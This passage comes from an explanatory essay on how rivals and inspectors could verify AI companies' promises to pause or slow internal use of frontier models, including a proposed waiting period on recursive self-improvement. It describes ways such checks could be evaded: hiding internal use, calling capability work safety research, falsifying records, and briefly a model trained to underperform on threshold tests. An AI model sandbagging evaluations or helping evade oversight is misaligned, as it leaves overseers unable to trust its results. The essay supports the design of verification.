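A company can also give up some of its control over the records. Mowshowitz reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal documents on what AI had contributed to research without human help, and figures for how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents over time. An inspector checking for secret research would want much the same data. METR's work took a team of about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks.

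But Anthropic still limited what it disclosed. It redacted most of the key evidence, withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and excluded certain topics from its interviews with METR. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's wish not to speed up other developers is a good reason to withhold how the models improve research, but a weaker reason to withhold whether staff are using a particular model.

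### Does suspicion have to end in a race?

Companies have reasons to doubt each other's sincerity. When Anthropic proposed a conditional pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down, and a competitor might well agree.

But a company that could cheat unnoticed will not necessarily do so, and a company that suspects its rival may still be better off holding back. In the repeated game described earlier, lasting mutual restraint was worth 30 to each company and an open race was worth 10. Suppose holding back while the rival secretly cheats is worth only 5, and cheating too is worth 10, the same as an open race.

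If each company has a 20% chance per period of detecting cheating, cheating against an honest rival is worth about 24.3. A company that cheats is therefore 5.7 worse off than if it held back when its rival is honest, and 5 better off when its rival is already cheating. It should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 53% likely to be cheating.

A 12% chance of detection is barely above the minimum needed in that game to deter a company that trusts its rival. At that level, cheating against an honest rival is worth 29.2, and a company would give up on restraint once it put the chance that its rival was cheating above 13%.

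Secrecy about internal deployment can therefore make restraint collapse even when nobody has cheated yet, but whether it does depends on the numbers. Better checking would make cheating less profitable and give each company less reason to suspect the other. If a company that cheated would keep a valuable lead after being caught, the companies would need far better checking than this example suggests.

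### What if companies hold back only their products?

In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, suggested that research would continue while companies withheld capabilities from the public. He had already replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's September essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this reply backed the argument without outlining any policy.

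Competitors could easily check a promise not to release a model publicly. Such a promise would also keep the model's dangerous capabilities away from criminals, which is most of what an agreement needs to do if the worry is that AI will help people attack computer networks.

An agreement that restricted only public release would do little to ease rivals' fear of losing the race, because companies could keep using their best models internally to build better ones. The gap between internal and public models would then grow. The Institute for Progress warns that such a gap could give one company much more economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion, though it calls these risks speculative.

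The promise would also end product launches, one of the few signs of what a rival has. Each company would have to guess what the others have, and might overestimate it. Monthly reports from an auditor on internal use would partly replace this information, but the companies would then again have to verify what happens in-house.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's November essay proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, between a full pause and a ban on releases. After training a model that substantially advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the cycle and give people time to study each new model.

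The essay's other proposals would help an inspector enforce the limit. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government bodies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. The authorities could stop a company from training a model or using it in-house if the risk was unacceptable or the model's safeguards did not match its capabilities.

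An assessment at the start of internal use would be particularly valuable because it would create a dated record that the model existed and that staff were about to use it. A company can now keep both facts to itself. Mowshowitz supports the assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement a determined company could not easily game.

Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen. During the wait, it can still use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe to run internally. The table lists the wait and some of Anthropic's other voluntary steps, with the evidence that would show whether it had taken them.

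| Step | Evidence of compliance | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models for now | Product menus and price lists | Anyone |
| No pretraining of the next model before January | Job schedules, chip logs and perhaps power readings | Anthropic |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model later than planned | Lists of permitted users, usage logs | Anthropic |
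| A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | The date when training finished, usage logs, changes to research code | Anthropic |
| The most sensitive models run only on restricted clusters | Access lists, network settings and a list of all clusters | Anthropic |
| Dozens of technical staff move to safety and security | Staff records and interviews | Anthropic and its employees |

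Outsiders can directly check only the pause in releases. Evaluators with wide access could check most of the other measures, but a rival would learn more from the delay in internal deployment if Anthropic named the model and gave dates. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports only that the company delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

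To verify the 14-day wait, an inspector would first need to know when it began. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but developers save many versions of a model during training, and an almost finished version may be nearly as useful for research. A company could also keep training a little longer and use the model in the meantime. The rule should therefore cover unfinished versions, and the company should record a dated hash of each saved version.

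The parties would also have to decide which models the wait applies to. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, a company could avoid the wait by describing a strong new model as a minor update. A score on tests chosen beforehand would be harder to dispute, although a company might train a model to do badly on them.

The exemption for safety research is probably the hardest part to verify. An agent that makes training more stable may be helping with safety, but it may also make the next model more capable. Inspectors could read a random sample of the model's prompts and answers. They could also examine the code for the next model, if the company records which AI system wrote each change. Neither check would catch a researcher who asked the model a question labelled as safety research, remembered the answer and coded the improvement by hand.

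The incentive to cheat depends on how much of the work the new model speeds up and how long the limit lasts. If the model speeds up the same half of the work as its predecessor, as in the earlier example, breaking the 14-day limit gains a company about one day, and no sensible company would risk its reputation for that. If it speeds up 80% of the work, breaking the 14-day limit gains about 17 days, and breaking a 90-day limit gains 107 days. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei's essay, so a gain of 107 days could change who leads.

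The more a new model adds to research, the more useful a speed limit becomes and the more tempting it is to break. Companies would therefore benefit from getting the inspections working while new models still add little.

Some critics object to giving a regulator this much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have that power, Freedom Bunker reports. Rival developers would worry that an agency could decide the race by extending one company's wait but not another's, so the agency would need to publish its criteria and apply them to every company.

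### Could a company keep a large breach secret?

A big research programme is hard to hide from the people working on it. Anthropic's staff answered Slack polls about their productivity with unreleased models, and METR could compare the results with spending on agents, code records and about 15 interviews. If several hundred researchers were using a forbidden model, some would know that it was forbidden, and one might report it. To hide the model's use, the company would also have to falsify several sets of records consistently.

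This is probably the best answer to the claim that internal use is invisible. It works especially well now, while AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, because a company must have many people use the model to get the full benefit.

The protection weakens as the models improve, because research that needs fewer people leaves fewer witnesses. In the earlier example, 30,000 agents needed only about 3,000 chips, and a handful of engineers might be able to supervise them. A rising score on the R&D Automation Index would therefore be a warning to inspectors as well as a measure of progress. The restricted clusters that protect Anthropic's most sensitive models from theft also reduce the number of witnesses.

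Inspectors can make up for some of these missing witnesses by checking access lists, testing random log entries and asking why certain chips were busy. If the company has declared every cluster, a small team of engineers would have to hide its work inside permitted jobs. Undeclared computing remains a problem, but a company that has to rent a secret cluster, keep its staff quiet and explain where its new ideas came from takes a greater risk than one that can misuse a model in-house.

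Another reply is that small breaches may not matter. An agreement to reduce the danger of runaway self-improvement can still work if one engineer asks a forbidden model for help with a bug. It has to prevent sustained use large enough to give one company a valuable lead. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on larger programmes and leave minor misuse to the company's own managers.

That is reasonable as long as the value of a breach is roughly proportional to its size, which may not be true. A few good ideas from a very capable model could save months of work, and the company would keep the benefit after it stopped using the model. In METR's interviews, Anthropic's staff described AI mainly as an assistant, so gains this large may still be unusual. But nobody has published a good estimate of how the value of secret research varies with the number of chips or people involved, and inspectors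 would need one to decide which breaches they can ignore.

Companies can also choose rules that suit the available evidence. The Institute for Progress proposes defining "pacing" as identifying the kinds of automated research that create severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging companies that pass a threshold to move staff and computing power to safer work. Under this definition, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

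Two companies might agree to limit research agents to a certain share of their chip-hours until the new model passes its safety tests, instead of banning all internal use for capability research. An auditor could estimate that share from job records and agent spending. A small error would matter less than under a complete ban, because the companies could set the limit below the level they considered dangerous. They would still have to agree on what a research agent is, and a more efficient company would get more research out of the same number of chips.

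A rule chosen only because it is easy to check may not serve the agreement's purpose. For example, inspectors could fully verify a ban on product names containing the word "Astra", but the ban would not make anyone safer. Companies need to consider how much danger remains when everyone obeys a rule, as well as how easily an inspector can verify compliance.

### Which promises are easiest to verify?

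Each stricter form of withholding is harder for outsiders to check than the one before. That order changes if there are inspectors with a complete list of chips, because they could rule out a large training run much more confidently than they could rule out that a developer is running a team of research agents.

The table separates a complete ban on running a model from a ban on using it for one purpose.

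| Promise | What a rival can check alone | What inspectors with broad access could check | Remaining difficulty | What a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public release | Almost everything, within days | Whether a product uses the withheld weights under another name | Slightly altered copies | Sales and customers |
| No limited access for outsiders | Very little | Contracts, accounts and access logs | Secret copies and government clients | Revenue, and perhaps a powerful ally |
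| No large new training run | Whether the company has suitable data centres, but rarely what they are doing | Chip-hours and job records | Reinforcement learning that looks like ordinary use | A better model |
| No internal use of any kind | Almost nothing | Whether anyone has loaded the weights outside a sealed cluster | Other copies and undeclared chips | Faster research |
| No internal use for capability research | Almost nothing | Logs, samples of prompts, research code and interviews | Deciding what counts as safety research | Faster research |
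| A waiting period before such research | Almost nothing | The same records, plus the date when training ended | Unfinished versions and disputed dates | A head start, limited by the length of the wait |
| No further training at all, including small updates | Almost nothing | Saved versions of the weights and records of every job | Small runs that use few chips | Anything from a minor repair to a new ability |

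A complete ban on internal use is easier to inspect than a ban on capability research, because inspectors need to find only one run to show a breach, and they don't have to establish what the engineers intended. But a company that can't run its model can't test or repair it, so the ban would be practical only for short periods or for a model the company is prepared to abandon.

As a compromise, a company could keep the withheld weights on a single cluster and let staff use them only for listed tests, with an inspector watching the logs. The company could continue its safety work, and the inspector would have one place to examine closely. Finding copies elsewhere would still require access to the company's other machines. If the company refused that access, its rival could reasonably treat its promise to withhold the model as only a statement of intent, and plan as if staff might be using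 the model.
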